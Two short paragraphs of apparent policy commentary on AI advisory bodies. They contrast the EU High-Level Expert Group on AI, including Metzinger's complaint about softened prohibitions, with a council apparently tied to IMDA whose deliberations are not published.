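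The European Commission recruited its High-Level Expert Group on AI through an open call in 2018, but critics still complained of industry influence. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, objected in 2019 that it had softened the absolute prohibitions he had helped to draft. Open recruitment evidently does not keep industry from dominating a group. The European Union later passed a binding AI Act even though the group's ethics guidelines were voluntary, which suggests that governments decide for themselves whether to legislate, whoever sits on their advisory bodies.

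Metzinger's account shows who disagreed about what in Brussels, but neither IMDA's report of the Council's first meeting nor the ministry's parliamentary answer attributes a proposal or an objection to any member. The Council's secretariat would ordinarily have kept minutes, but the OECD's database entry describes the Council's reports as not public. Members may have disagreed sharply over audits or layoffs without the published guidance showing it.
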